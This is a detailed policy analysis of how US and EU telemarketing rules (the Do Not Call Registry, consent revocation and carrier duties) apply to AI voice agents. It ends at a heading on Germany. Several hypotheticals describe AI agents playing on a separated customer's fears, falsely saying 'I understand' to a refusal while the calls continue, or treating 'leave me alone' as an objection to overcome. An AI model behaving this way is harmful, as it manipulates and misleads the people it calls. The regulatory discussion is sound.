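Choi and colleagues suggest that once people can no longer tell AI callers from human ones, they may assume that every caller is an AI and become less cooperative with human callers too. If so, a disclosure rule that most companies obeyed would also benefit honest human callers.

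People who consent to automated calls and are told that the caller is an AI still can't know in advance what it will say. Suppose Omar agrees in writing to sales calls from a home-security company. During a call he mentions that his wife has just moved out, and the AI agent begins to talk about the dangers of living alone. Omar could not have considered that pitch when he signed the form, because the agent based it on something he said later.

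A human salesperson could do the same, so unpredictability alone does not justify a stricter rule for machines. The stronger reason is that the company could learn from thousands of calls that recently separated people respond to fear, and have every agent appeal to their fears that same afternoon. A consent form could go beyond FCC requirements and limit this, for instance by barring the agent from using what Omar says about his private life to sell to him.

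## The National Do Not Call Registry

Live salespeople don't need consent to call, but since 2003 people have been able to refuse most of these calls at once by adding their number to the National Do Not Call Registry. The registry is the largest US trial of opting out of sales calls, so its record helps in judging what would happen if AI voice agents were covered by the same rule.

### How the registry works

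Anyone can register a number for free, online or by calling from that number. Registering adds the number to a list that sellers must check before they dial. It does not block any calls, so a seller that skips the check can still get through.

The FTC originally intended registrations to last five years. Congress removed the limit in February 2008, before the first registrations expired, so nobody has had to register again, according to the FTC's *Biennial Report to Congress*.

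Sellers subscribe each year and download the registered numbers by area code. According to the FTC's guidance for businesses, they receive only the numbers and must certify under penalty of law that they will use the list only to avoid calling those numbers. Each seller needs its own subscription, so a call centre with ten clients cannot buy the list once and use it for all of them. Sellers must update their calling lists at least every 31 days, so a newly registered person may wait a month for the calls to stop.

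The list is cheap. A year's access costs $85 per area code from October 2026, with the first five free and a maximum of $23,425, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Announces Increased Telemarketer Fees to Access the National Do Not Call* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Telemarketers face $85 per area code as FTC raises Do Not Call*, explains that the FTC has no choice about the amount. Congress fixed a fee of $54 for 2009 and tied it to consumer prices, so the new fee is

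54 × 333.952 / 211.702 ≈ $85.18, rounded to $85

where the two index figures are average prices for the years ending in June 2026 and June 2008. A company that pays the maximum gets about 11,000 registered numbers for each dollar. A local roofer who calls in one or two area codes pays nothing.

The registry covers only some live calls, as the table shows.

| Live call to a registered number | Does the registry bar it? |
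| --- | --- |
| Sales call from a company the person has never dealt with | Yes |
| Sales call from a company the person bought from in the past 18 months | No, unless the person has told the company to stop |
| Sales call from a company the person made an inquiry to in the past three months | No, unless the person has told the company to stop |
| Sales call with the person's signed permission | No |
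| Political call, or a charity asking for donations | No |
| Survey | No, unless the caller also tries to sell something |

The FTC and the FCC have slightly different rules on calling existing customers. The FTC's rule in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, allows calls for 540 days after a purchase and 90 days after an inquiry, while the FCC's allows them for 18 months and three months. A call made 545 days after a purchase would comply with the FCC's rule but break the FTC's.

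People can also refuse calls from individual companies. Sellers already had to keep their own do-not-call lists before 2003, and the FCC's order in the Federal Register (2003) describes the registry as a supplement to those lists, which serve people who would rather choose which companies to refuse. Under the FCC's rules in the eCFR, a request to one company lasts five years, while a registration lasts until the person cancels it or the number is reassigned. A request also ends the exemption that lets a company call its existing customers, even if the person keeps buying from it.

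Under the statute published by govinfo, people can sue only after a second unlawful call from the same company within twelve months, so someone who gets one call from each of fifty companies cannot sue any of them. Careful companies also have a defence. The FCC excuses an error only if the company has written procedures, trained staff, a record of numbers it may not call, and a copy of the registry no more than 31 days old.

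For now, the registry makes little difference to sales calls by AI agents, which require consent whether or not the number is listed. A roofing company may have an employee call last year's customer about gutters, but it needs her permission before having an AI agent call.

The consent and registry rules could conflict in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, where spoken consent now seems to be enough for a machine-voice sales call. The registry's exception for permission requires a signed agreement. A company whose AI agent calls a customer with only her spoken consent might therefore satisfy the consent rule but break the registry rule if her number is on the list. The company could answer that the FCC's definition of a telephone solicitation excludes any call made with the person's permission and does not specify that the permission must be written.

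### What the registry has achieved

People registered more than 10 million numbers in the registry's first four days and almost 52 million in its first three months. The table gives figures from the FTC's *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025) for fiscal years ending on 30 September.

| Fiscal year | Registered numbers | Organisations using the list | Robocall complaints | Live-caller complaints |
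| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 244.3 million | 12,107 | 3.43 million | 1.10 million |
| 2023 | 249.5 million | 10,347 | 1.16 million | 0.73 million |
| 2025 | 258.5 million | 9,725 | 1.60 million | 0.80 million |

Of the organisations using the list in 2025, 1,834 paid a total of $17.7 million, and 7,182 accessed five or fewer area codes for free. The other 709 claimed to be exempt but used the list anyway. Some exempt callers evidently want to avoid people who object to calls, perhaps because such people are unlikely to donate or buy.

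These figures show that people want the registry, but not how many calls it has prevented. Finding that out would require knowing how many calls sellers would have made without it. The fall in the number of organisations using the list could mean that fewer companies sell by telephone, more rely on consent, or more ignore the law.

Complaints are a poor measure of how many robocalls people receive. Complaints about robocalls fell by two-thirds between 2021 and 2023, then rose by 46 percent in 2025. *Robocalls* (2026), a study of spam and fraud calls, reports that the number of scam and telemarketing robocalls rose by only 15.6 percent in 2025. Comparing the FTC's 2025 complaint rate with the monthly number of robocalls to Americans by April 2026 gives roughly one complaint for every 31,000 calls. A small change in how many people complain would therefore look like a large change in the number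 of robocalls.

The breakdown by type of caller is slightly more informative. The FTC accepts complaints about robocalls from anyone, but it checks that a number is on the registry before accepting a complaint about a live caller. The 802,144 live-caller complaints in 2025 amount to one for every 322 registered numbers. That rate is consistent with most live sellers obeying the list, but also with people not reporting the calls.

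In 2025, Arizona had the most complaints per person but ranked 40th for registrations, while New Hampshire ranked first for registrations and 19th for complaints. Registration may have protected people in New Hampshire, but callers may also choose states for other reasons, such as residents' age, so comparing states does not establish whether registration reduces unwanted calls.

The registry may also redirect calls to other people instead of preventing them. Suppose a call centre has enough staff for 5,000 calls a day. If half the people in its area register, it may call the other half twice as often. The people who register would benefit, but some of the calls they avoid would go to neighbours who have never heard of the registry.

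### Callers who ignore the list or hide their numbers

The Congressional Research Service observes that scammers often ignore the list. A telemarketing fine does little to deter someone who plans to steal a person's savings, and callers don't have to prove that they subscribe to the registry before dialling.

Technology has made the registry easier to evade since 2003. Internet calling lets people place cheap calls from anywhere, and false caller ID, or "spoofing", hides who they are. A registered person who receives a spoofed sales call usually can't work out whom to complain about or sue. She also can't show that two calls came from the same company, which she must do to sue.

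Defenders of the registry often argue that it was meant only for law-abiding sellers, so criminals' calls are not evidence against it. This is largely right. If AI voice agents moved to an opt-out rule, the same kind of companies would obey it as obey the registry now. But the argument does not address the registry's other weaknesses, several of which affect calls from honest companies.

### Exemptions that surprise people

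The registry's rules exempt calls to existing customers. The FTC told Congress that many people think these calls break the rules, because they do not know about the exemption or do not realise that they have a "relationship" with the caller. One small purchase creates a relationship, and asking about a price creates one for three months. The FCC's definition does not clearly require that a human answer the question, so a company's AI agent could take inquiries and build a list of people whom its salespeople may call back.

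Companies with several brands add to the confusion. A sister company may use the exemption if its name and products are similar enough that the customer would expect its call. A customer of Acme Roofing might expect a call from Acme Gutters, but not from a lender with the same owner.

Some companies have tried to apply the exemption too broadly. The FTC has sued sellers that treated a sweepstakes entry form as a business relationship, and others that bought names from lead generators and claimed the relationship as their own. More recently, it has sued what it calls "consent farms", websites that use free prizes or job offers to get permission for dozens or hundreds of companies to call.

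The FTC's rule is stricter than the FCC's on this point. The caller must get consent to robocalls directly from the person, not through a lead generator. The Eleventh Circuit's decision against the FCC's one-to-one rule did not affect this requirement. But people cannot claim the TCPA's $500 awards for breaches of the FTC's rule, so sellers face less legal risk from the people they call.

Political, charitable and survey calls are exempt for a different reason. In 2005 the FCC explained that the registry does not cover them because they are not "telephone solicitations" as Congress defined the term. People who find pollsters as annoying as salespeople have no equivalent list for refusing their calls.

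### Numbers that change hands

The registry records a person's objection to marketing calls under a telephone number, which the telephone company eventually reassigns to somebody else if the person gives it up.

The FTC's contractor checks for these changes every month. It removes a number only if the number has been disconnected and then reconnected under a different name and a different address, so people who keep their number when they switch telephone companies stay registered. The new holder of a removed number has to register it again, and may get sales calls until then. Numbers that are disconnected but not yet reassigned stay on the list, so the total of 258.5 million somewhat overstates how many working lines the list covers.

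Consent records can also become outdated when a phone number changes hands. Suppose Ruth agrees to calls from her bank's AI agent, then changes her number, and her old number goes to Luis. The bank's records still show consent for that number, even though Luis never agreed to the calls.

The FCC created the Reassigned Numbers Database for this situation. Each month, telephone companies report which numbers were permanently disconnected and when. The bank enters the number and the date of Ruth's consent, and the database shows whether the number has been disconnected since. If it wrongly returns "no", the bank is not liable for calling Luis.

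The Congressional Research Service writes that callers *must* check the database before making automated calls. The text of the FCC's rule makes checking a condition of that defence, not a separate duty, but a company that skips the check takes a considerable risk. An AI agent cannot avoid the risk by asking for Ruth at the start of the call, because by then it has called Luis with an artificial voice. The agent can at least record his answer so that the bank does not call him again.

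### Penalties

The FTC has done better than the FCC at collecting money. Since 2003 it has filed 173 lawsuits over unwanted calls, against 570 companies and 449 individuals, and collected nearly $400 million. That averages about $18 million a year, close to what law-abiding sellers paid for access to the list in 2025.

Other recoveries depend heavily on whether the defendant can pay. In 2024 the Department of Justice recovered $9.9 million from an Idaho man for thousands of spoofed robocalls. That year it also obtained a $10 million penalty against a company that had helped place billions of illegal robocalls, but the company did not have to pay because it could not afford to.

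The law allows penalties of up to $53,088 per registry violation, but the FTC struggles to enforce them because the worst offenders are hard to find and often have no money left by the time a court rules.

### Whether texts count

The FCC's rules apply the registry to marketing texts as well as calls. Some courts now disagree because the statute lets a person sue after receiving more than one "telephone call" and does not mention texts. A Georgia court dismissed a claim on that ground in February 2026.

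There is also a textual argument that section 227(c) covers text messages. The FCC's definition of a solicitation includes "a telephone call or message", and the Ninth Circuit held in *Howard* that a text is a call under section 227(b). It would be odd for "call" to include texts in one section but not the other. But Congress used "telephone call", a narrower phrase than "call", in the provision creating the right to sue.

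The dispute matters for AI because an agent can hold a sales conversation by text, which does not trigger the consent requirement for artificial voices. Since *Duguid*, texting a stored list of numbers generally does not require consent either. The registry is then the main federal limit on texts to people who have not agreed to them. If those people cannot sue over the texts, they must rely on regulators or state law.

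### From lists to duties on telephone companies

Regulators have increasingly turned to the companies that carry the calls. A scammer abroad can ignore the registry, but still needs a telephone company to bring the call into the United States.

One of these duties is to authenticate caller ID through a system called STIR/SHAKEN, which most large telephone companies had to adopt by June 2021. The company where a call begins attaches a digital signature to vouch for the caller's number, and companies further along the route can check it. The signature is lost if any part of the route uses older equipment that does not run on internet technology. A valid signature also does not show that a call is lawful, because a company that calls people on the registry from its own number can still get one.

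Telephone companies must also know their customers and help to trace illegal calls. An investigator asks the company that delivered a call where it came from, then asks the company before it, and so on back to the source. Each company has 24 hours to answer. Since 2025, all telephone companies have had to use a reasonable list of numbers that never make calls, such as unused numbers, and block calls that appear to come from them.

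The FCC enforces these duties partly through its Robocall Mitigation Database. Every company that carries voice calls must file a description of how it fights illegal robocalls, and other companies may not accept calls directly from a company that isn't listed. Removal therefore cuts a company off from the US network. In August and September 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,300 companies for failing to keep their filings accurate.

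The database now holds over 11,000 filings, and the FCC is concerned that bad companies can get in, or come back after removal. In July 2026 it proposed to require more information from companies, check new applicants more carefully, make removal easier, keep removed companies out and carry out audits. Two proposals from April and May 2026 would specify what telephone companies must learn about their customers and about the companies that send them calls.

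The FCC also wants to clarify who has to file. It is concerned that some businesses provide voice service without realising that the rules apply to them, and it reads the definition broadly, regardless of what technology a business uses or what it calls its product. A platform that sells AI voice agents together with telephone lines could well be covered, but a company that supplies only the language model probably would not be, because it does not connect anyone to the telephone network.

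Megaw (2026) reports in *Oregon Pushes Robocall Crackdown After Americans Got 29.6 Billion Scam Calls* that a coalition from all 50 states urged the FCC to strengthen its rules. Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database* describes further suggestions from state attorneys general. On 19 November 2026, the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecommunications firms from direct access to US telephone numbers, according to Phillips (2026) in *Fed up with robocalls?*.

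These measures are better suited than the registry to callers who break the law on purpose, because they do not depend on the caller's cooperation. But they also have limits. In March 2024 a federal judge dismissed an FTC case against an internet telephone company, finding that the company was protected by Section 230, a law that shields online services from liability for other people's content. Telephone companies also cannot easily tell whether a sales call is lawful. They can see that a customer made 100,000 short calls in a day, but not whether the people called had signed a consent form or bought something last year.

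Blocking software can also make mistakes. A telephone company may block calls that its software identifies as unwanted, but it must let customers turn the blocking off and give callers a place to complain about errors. A clinic's AI agent that makes hundreds of one-minute reminder calls each morning may look much like a robocaller, so honest users of AI agents also have reason to want accurate caller ID.

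### When a call is worth making

The registry has had help from the cost of labour, which made many unwanted calls unprofitable. A simple calculation shows what changes with AI agents. On average, a call pays if

s·m > c + q·D

where *s* is the share of calls that end in a sale, *m* is the profit on a sale before the cost of calling, *c* is the cost of a call, *D* is the damages for an unlawful call, and *q* is the chance that a given call leads the company to pay them.

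The figures in the table are illustrative. They assume that one call in 500 ends in a sale (*s* = 0.2 percent) and that each sale is worth $200.

| | Human caller | AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average earnings per call, *s·m* | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| Cost of the call, *c* | $1.00 | $0.15 |
| Result before any damages | −$0.60 | +$0.25 |
| Sales needed to break even before damages | 1 in 200 calls | 1 in 1,333 calls |

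The human call loses money even if it is legal, so the company has no reason to make it. The AI call makes 25 cents. With damages of $500, it is profitable as long as *q* is below 0.25/500, or 1 in 2,000. If courts always tripled the damages to $1,500, the threshold would be 1 in 6,000. At the FTC's maximum penalty of $53,088, it would be about 1 in 212,000.

The settlement over the soundboard campaign for NorthStar gives a rough idea of damages in practice. It was $1.85 million, or about 2.4 cents for each call in the campaign, not counting legal fees. A company whose AI agent made a profit of 25 cents a call could pay that and keep nine-tenths of the profit. However, the class action covered only a small part of the campaign, and a company could not count on paying so little.

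NorthStar's rate of one customer for every 519,000 calls also shows that the assumed success rate can't be taken for granted. Even if each customer had been worth $2,000, a call would have earned less than half a cent. The campaign failed even though many of the calls presumably went unanswered and cost far less than 15 cents.

The calculation leaves out the time of the people called. If one call in 500 leads to a sale and each call takes 20 seconds of somebody's time, the company uses almost three hours of other people's time for each $200 sale. A human caller's wages limited this indirectly, because 500 calls would have cost the company $500, compared with $75 for the AI agent.

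Sellers have one financial reason to respect the registry, since people who register are probably less likely to buy. Suppose one registered person in 2,000 would buy, so that a call to a registered number earns 10 cents on average before the cost of the call. If an AI agent cost 15 cents a call, the company would lose money by calling registered numbers and would gladly skip them. If the cost fell to 5 cents, the same calls would be profitable, and only the law would stop the company from making them.

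This is a strong argument against simply moving AI agents to the opt-out rule. Companies could then call every unregistered number as long as the calls were profitable, and in this example AI calls would be profitable at less than a sixth of the success rate that a human caller needs. Many more people would probably register in response, but registering would also cut them off from live salespeople whose calls they had been willing to take.

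### What a list of numbers cannot express

A registration records only that a number's holder does not want sales calls, but people's wishes are often more specific.

At present, someone who accepts sales calls from people but not from AI agents can stay off the registry and sign no consent forms. Live salespeople may then call her, but AI agents may not, because they need her prior consent. If AI agents came under the registry instead of the consent rule, she would have to accept both or refuse both, unless she refused the AI agents one company at a time.

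The opposite preference, to accept calls from AI agents but not from people, is harder to express even now. Suppose Elena finds it easier to say no to software than to a person, so she registers her number and signs a form that lets an insurer's AI agent call her. The insurer could argue that she has agreed in writing to hear from it, which would also lift the registry's protection against calls from its human salespeople.

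The registry also covers calls as a whole and cannot block only part of one. When Elena's dentist calls to remind her of an appointment, the registry's rules allow the call because nobody is selling anything. If the receptionist then offers teeth whitening, it becomes a sales call, but the rules still allow it because Elena has been a patient within the past 18 months. She cannot use the registry to accept reminders but refuse offers. She can tell the clinic to stop its sales calls, but she has to make a separate request to each business that combines reminders with offers.

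The FTC could add a column to the registry for people who refuse AI agents and another for those who accept reminders but not sales pitches. One extra character for each of the 258.5 million numbers would take up about 259 megabytes, so storage is no obstacle. Explaining the choices to the public would be harder. Sellers would also learn more about people than they do now, when they receive only a number.

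A seller would still check a more detailed list before dialing, but an AI agent may decide to offer teeth whitening only after Elena mentions a wedding during the call. For her choice on the list to affect that offer, the company would have to include it in the agent's instructions, and the agent would have to follow them. If Elena shares a landline with her husband, the agent would also need to know which of them had answered.

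## Telling the caller to stop: the revocation rules from 2015 to 2026

The National Do Not Call Registry does little for someone who has agreed to a company's machine-voice calls. It does not cover informational calls, and signed permission overrides it for sales calls. To stop them, the person has to withdraw consent, which the FCC calls revocation.

The TCPA does not specify how people can revoke their consent to calls, so the FCC has made the rules. From 2015 it let people revoke consent in any reasonable way. Since 25 November 2026, a company has been able to name one method and disregard requests made in any other way, at least for informational calls. An AI voice agent may therefore recognize a request to stop that the company using it has no duty to act on.

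### Any reasonable means

In 2015 the FCC ruled that people could revoke consent in "any reasonable manner" that made their wishes clear. A company could offer its own opt-out line but could not make people use it. The FCC's *Strengthening the Ability of Consumers To Stop Robocalls* (2024) restates the test for disputed cases. A court considers all the circumstances, including whether the person could reasonably expect the request to reach the caller and whether the caller could act on it without undue burden.

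Both points favour the person called when the caller is an AI agent. Someone who has just discussed an appointment with the agent can reasonably expect it to recognise "stop calling me", and the software can add a number to a list with one command. Under the 2015 test, callers' duties would have grown as their software improved.

In February 2024 the FCC turned the ruling into formal rules. Three methods always counted as a valid opt-out: a voice or keypress request during the call, a reply text such as "stop", and a website or telephone number the caller provided for opting out. A person who used another method, such as a voicemail, had to produce evidence of the request, and the caller could then try to show that the method was unreasonable. The FCC also barred callers from designating an exclusive method, because it thought doing so could put "a significant obstacle" in people's way.

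Callers had to stop calling within a reasonable time, up to ten business days. The FCC had proposed 24 hours, but many commenters, including consumer organisations, persuaded it that callers needed longer. Ten business days still looks generous for automated systems. At the Chinese lender's rate of almost two AI calls a day, a person could receive about 28 more calls in the two weeks after refusing. A court might not accept two weeks as a "reasonable time" for a company whose software can update its list in seconds.

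The most contested part of the 2024 rules became known as "revoke all". One refusal would end all of a company's calls and texts that needed consent, so a customer who texted "stop" to a bank's payment reminder would also stop the bank's automated voice calls. Calls that needed no consent, such as certain fraud alerts, could continue until the customer refused one of them. After that, everything except emergency calls had to stop.

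### Why "revoke all" never applied

The rules were due to take effect on 11 April 2025, but four days earlier the FCC postponed "revoke all" for a year. Banks had explained that a refusal sent to one business unit would have to reach every other unit, and that larger banks had many units with separate calling systems. In January 2026 the FCC postponed "revoke all" again, to 31 January 2027, because it was considering a change and did not want companies to pay for systems they might never need.

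The FCC rewrote the "revoke all" provision of its 2024 rules before it took effect, as Gayed (2026) says in *The FCC Rewrote Its Robocall Rules Before They Ever Took Effect*, but other parts of those rules did take effect. Manatt's *FCC Delays “Revoke All” Provision of New Revocation Rules* lists the ten-day limit and the ban on exclusive methods among them.

In September 2025, the American Bankers Association and the National Consumer Law Center, which disagree about much else in the TCPA, jointly asked the FCC to reconsider its "revoke all" rule. The FCC proposed changes the following month (Privacy World, *FCC Proposes Amendments to TCPA Consent Revocation Rules*, 2025), and no commenter opposed modifying the rule. Supporters of a change argued that someone who stopped payment reminders might not realise that fraud alerts, login codes and notices of power cuts would stop too. The bankers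 cited a survey in which 62 percent of respondents worried about losing messages from their bank, including fraud alerts.

Login codes are a better example than fraud alerts because an exemption already allowed banks to send fraud alerts without consent under certain conditions, and it does not mention login codes. That exemption was part of the reason the FCC declined in 2024 to give fraud alerts special treatment. But it covered only cellphone numbers that customers had given the bank themselves, a limit the FCC relaxed in 2026.

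The National Consumer Law Center supported letting companies limit a refusal to one type of message, but only if the message clearly disclosed this limit and the company offered an automated way to stop every type. The FCC made the change without imposing the second condition, and asked for further comment on that condition.

### The order of October 2026

Gayed reports that the commissioners voted 3–0 to adopt the new order on 30 September 2026. They released it the next day, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026), which quotes the final text.

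A company may now treat a refusal made in response to an informational call or text as applying only to "the specific category" of message that prompted it. The company may also designate one or more of these methods as the exclusive way to refuse:

- a voice- or keypress-activated opt-out mechanism during the call;
- a reply text containing "stop", "quit", "end", "revoke", "opt out", "cancel" or "unsubscribe";
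- a website or telephone number that the company provides for opting out.

The company must clearly and conspicuously disclose its chosen method in the call or text. It can then disregard refusals made any other way. A company that designates no method must still accept any reasonable one.

An AI agent that composes its own sentences could omit the disclosure, or the person could speak before hearing it. In either case, the company would struggle to argue that it had limited how that person could refuse. It would do better to play the disclosure as a fixed sentence at the start of every call.

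In a draft of the order published on 9 September, the FCC reasoned that all three methods were simple and that the change would encourage more companies to offer automated opt-outs. The draft cites the National Consumer Law Center's *Reply Comments* (2026), joined by EPIC, Consumer Action and the National Consumers League, as supporting exclusive methods that were "easy and automated" and clearly disclosed. The FCC rejected a debt collectors' association's request to let collectors use procedures from other agencies' rules, including one that requires refusals to be in writing.

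The new rule does not define a "category". This matters little for a recording, which usually has one subject, but an AI agent may move from an appointment to an unpaid bill in the same conversation. If the person then refuses further calls, the refusal could apply to appointment reminders, billing calls or both. A company could also divide its messages into many narrow categories. The FCC considered the burden of refusing more than once "minimal", which is plausible if a company has three categories but not if it has twelve.

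Sales calls remain under stricter rules. A person who responds to a marketing call or text by telling the company to stop withdraws consent to all its future marketing robocalls and texts. Every machine-voice sales call must also include an automated opt-out that works by voice or keypress, so the seller cannot just send people to a website. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) defended this opt-out as one of the few ways people can stop calls without help.

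### The same refusal in two calls

Suppose Grace has agreed to let an eye clinic's AI agent call her cellphone with appointment reminders and billing notices, and has also signed a form allowing sales calls. The agent calls one day to remind her about an eye test and another day to offer her a discount on contact lenses. Both times she says, "I'm done with these, leave me alone," and the agent replies, "I understand."

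The table shows how each version of the rules applies to her refusal, assuming all the calls rely on her consent rather than on an exemption.

| Rules | Refusal during the reminder | Refusal during the sales call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 ruling | Very likely ends the reminders; less clear for other calls | Very likely ends the sales calls; less clear for other calls |
| 2024 rules as written | Ends reminders, billing calls and sales calls | Ends reminders, billing calls and sales calls |
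| 2024 rules with "revoke all" postponed | Ends at least the reminders | Ends at least the sales calls |
| November 2026, no exclusive method | Ends at least the reminders | Ends all sales calls from the clinic |
| November 2026, keypress as the exclusive method | The clinic may disregard it | Probably still ends all sales calls |

Grace's refusal should count wherever the clinic has to accept any reasonable method of revoking consent. Her word "these" could mean eye tests or contact lenses, but "leave me alone" is hard to read as anything other than a request to stop calling.

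Now suppose the agent opens every call by saying, "To stop these calls, press 9." If Grace instead refuses aloud during a reminder, the FCC's rule would still allow the clinic to call again about her next appointment. She will probably be surprised, because the agent told her it understood, and the clinic might face a complaint that the reply was deceptive.

The result could differ if the clinic designated a voice-activated mechanism instead of a key. The agent is automated and interactive, and it responds to voice, so Grace could argue that she used the mechanism when she told the agent to stop. The clinic might answer that only a particular phrase, such as "opt out", activates it. The FCC's wording does not settle this, so a company in that position is safest accepting any clear refusal.

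Grace is better protected in the sales call because the FCC has a separate rule on company do-not-call lists. When a person asks a telemarketer not to call again, the telemarketer must record the request at that time. The rule does not require a particular method for making the request, and the draft order did not amend it. The clinic would probably have to stop its sales calls even though Grace spoke instead of pressing 9.

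Her legal remedy may be weaker, though. If her words were a do-not-call request but did not revoke her consent, she would probably have to sue under section 227(c) instead of section 227(b). Section 227(c) requires at least two calls and gives careful companies a defence.

The do-not-call rule also applies to machine-voice calls that companies make to home lines under an exemption from the consent requirement. If the clinic had called Grace's landline under such an exemption, her spoken refusal would have counted. Her right to refuse a reminder aloud is therefore stronger if she never agreed to receive it than if she did. Nothing in the draft suggests that the FCC intended this.

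Courts might reject exclusive methods of revoking consent. Since *McLaughlin*, they can decide for themselves when consent ends, and people can ordinarily withdraw permission by clearly telling the person they gave it to. The Eleventh Circuit struck down the one-to-one rule because the FCC had added conditions to giving consent. Grace could argue that an exclusive method likewise adds a condition to withdrawing it. The draft's one-sentence section on legal authority does not address this argument.

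### The cost of understanding a refusal

Banks told the FCC that recognising refusals in people's own words would require expensive systems. Electricity companies said that unlimited variations in wording forced them to rely on employees. Another commenter accused some people of avoiding simple opt-out instructions and using ambiguous phrases so that they could sue. A JD Supra article about the 2024 rules similarly complained that companies would have to train their systems to interpret ordinary language.

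These concerns are reasonable for an email to a branch manager or a voicemail left at the wrong office, since somebody has to find the message and match it to a telephone number. They are much less convincing when someone refuses during a conversation with an AI agent, because the company has already paid for software that interprets ordinary language. If the agent can negotiate a payment plan, the company has little reason to object to the cost of making it recognize "leave me alone" as a refusal.

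Mistakes could still be expensive. Suppose the speech recognition and the language model each handle 97 percent of refusals correctly, and the command that updates the company's list works 99 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the share of refusals that take effect is

0.97 × 0.97 × 0.99 ≈ 0.931

At these rates, which are invented for illustration, about 69 of every 1,000 refusals would have no effect. If the company called each of those 69 people once more, it could owe $34,500 at $500 a call, even if it had been careful. Avoiding this liability may be worth more to companies than any saving in processing costs.

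Making a keypress the only way to opt out largely removes the company's risk but leaves the people it calls worse off. If 1,000 people refused aloud and none pressed the key, the company could lawfully keep calling all 1,000. Accepting spoken refusals would stop the calls for about 931 of them.

The FCC could have dealt with the risk of mistakes more narrowly, for example by letting a company designate a key as the guaranteed method while still requiring it to honour any refusal its agent recognised. That might tempt companies to make their agents worse at recognising refusals, so the FCC could require regular testing, and courts could check recordings of disputed calls.

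The FCC's cost analysis in the draft contains no figures on how often software misses a refusal, and the experiments with automated callers offer only indirect evidence. The Chinese lender's software could not recognise objections to its calls, but it was much simpler than a modern language model.

A useful test would have volunteers with different accents refuse calls in a few hundred different ways, including indirect ones such as "lose my number". Researchers would then check whether the agent acknowledged each refusal, whether the company added the number to its do-not-call list, and whether it called again after ten business days. The last two checks matter most, because an agent can apologize without the calls stopping.

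### Trying to change the person's mind

The FCC allows companies to send a text confirming a refusal, but it specified in 2024 that a request for clarification must not "seek to persuade the recipient to reconsider". That limit concerns texts, and the revocation rules contain no equivalent for what an AI agent says during an informational call.

The rule for sales calls comes closer to banning counteroffers. Once a person uses the automated opt-out, the system must add their number to the company's do-not-call list and end the call immediately. But if the opt-out works only by keypress, the agent can keep talking until the person presses the key.

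Human salespeople also respond to "not interested" with another offer, and those words are not a request to end all future calls. An AI agent has to distinguish such a request from a customer turning down an offer, and a company's instructions may make it worse at doing so. An agent instructed to steer customers back to the subject, like the one Kaewtawee and colleagues built, might treat "leave me alone" as another objection to overcome.

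A complete ban on further questions would be too strict now that refusals can apply to one category. Grace might benefit from being asked, "Do you want to stop the reminders, or all our calls?" but not from, "Are you sure? People who miss eye tests can lose their sight." The FCC could allow one neutral question and treat silence as a refusal of everything. It applied that default to clarification texts in 2024 but left it out of the revised rule in the September draft.

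### Questions still open

The FCC is considering further changes. The bankers, the National Consumer Law Center and the debt collectors' association ACA International proposed several of them in a joint letter in June 2026. Initial comments were due on 25 November, and replies are due by 28 December.

The letter suggests shortening the deadline for honouring a refusal from ten business days to seven, unless the company can show it reasonably needs longer. The FCC has asked whether companies that designate an exclusive automated method should have to act faster than others. They probably should, since they justified the exclusive method by saying it makes refusals easier to process.

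The FCC also asked whether to require companies to offer a single way, possibly automated, to stop all calls that need consent. One commenter objected that the TCPA does not require this and that it would burden callers. For AI agents the burden seems small, because the agent could offer the choice in one sentence. The FCC also asked whether to require companies that send automated texts to accept refusals by reply. Companies can currently use systems that do not receive replies if every text discloses this and gives another way to refuse.

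Electricity companies want the FCC to confirm that a refusal applies only to the telephone number concerned, not to every number on the customer's account. Someone with a cellphone and a landline would then have to refuse twice. This could make sense if two people share an account, but it would be a nuisance for someone who lives alone.

Under the letter's proposal, a company could call to confirm a refusal up to the end of the next business day. This is riskier with AI agents than with recordings. A recording could confirm the refusal in ten seconds, but an AI agent could start another conversation with someone who had just asked to be left alone. If the FCC allows such calls, it should apply the same ban on persuasion that it adopted for clarification texts.

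Under the letter, a division of a company would also count as a separate caller if it obtained its own consent and always presented itself under its own name. Many customers would expect this, since someone who refuses calls from a bank's credit card division may still want to hear from its mortgage division. But AI agents make separate identities very easy to create. A bank could run one agent under six names with six voices, and a customer who wanted to stop all the calls might have to refuse each identity separately.

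## Countries that require consent before automated marketing calls

Many countries regulate machine calls more strictly than live ones, but they define a machine call differently. In the US, the stricter rules apply if the voice is artificial or prerecorded. In the EU, they apply if no human intervenes, and in the UK, if the call contains recorded sound. Germany requires consent for every sales call to a consumer, so the definition matters much less there.

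### The EU's test of human intervention

Article 13 of the EU's 2002 ePrivacy Directive requires a business to get a person's consent before marketing to them with automated calling systems "without human intervention". For live sales calls, each member state chooses between opt-in and opt-out. The Directive's preamble justifies the opt-out option partly on the grounds that live calls cost the seller more. The Senate committee made much the same argument in 1991.

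Calls from an AI agent that dials from a list and conducts the whole conversation seem to require consent under this test. People write the agent's instructions and choose the numbers, but they did the same for the message machines that the Directive was meant to cover. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice also read "electronic mail" in the article broadly, applying it to advertisements displayed in an inbox.

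The test is harder to apply when a human plays some part. A soundboard operator chooses every recorded clip, and a company could pay a supervisor to watch 50 AI calls at once and take over if one goes wrong. If "human intervention" means taking part in the conversation, the consent rule may not cover soundboard calls, and the company could argue that it doesn't cover supervised AI calls either. If it means placing the call, the rule covers both, but it might also cover a salesperson whose computer dials for them.

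In January 2017 the European Commission proposed a regulation to replace the Directive. The proposal defined an automated system as one that can start calls by itself and transmit sounds that are "not live speech". This definition would have covered soundboard whatever the operator did, and probably AI agents too, although a company might have argued that speech composed during a call is "live".

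*An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Van Hoboken and colleagues, 2017), a study for the European Parliament, welcomed the proposed regulation but recommended clarifying several definitions. It also recommended stating in the law that consent can never justify a disproportionate interference with privacy. That might have helped someone like Omar, who agreed to sales calls but not to an agent that used his separation to frighten him. The EU's institutions never agreed on the regulation, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, so the 2002 Directive still applies.

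### Germany's consent rule for live calls

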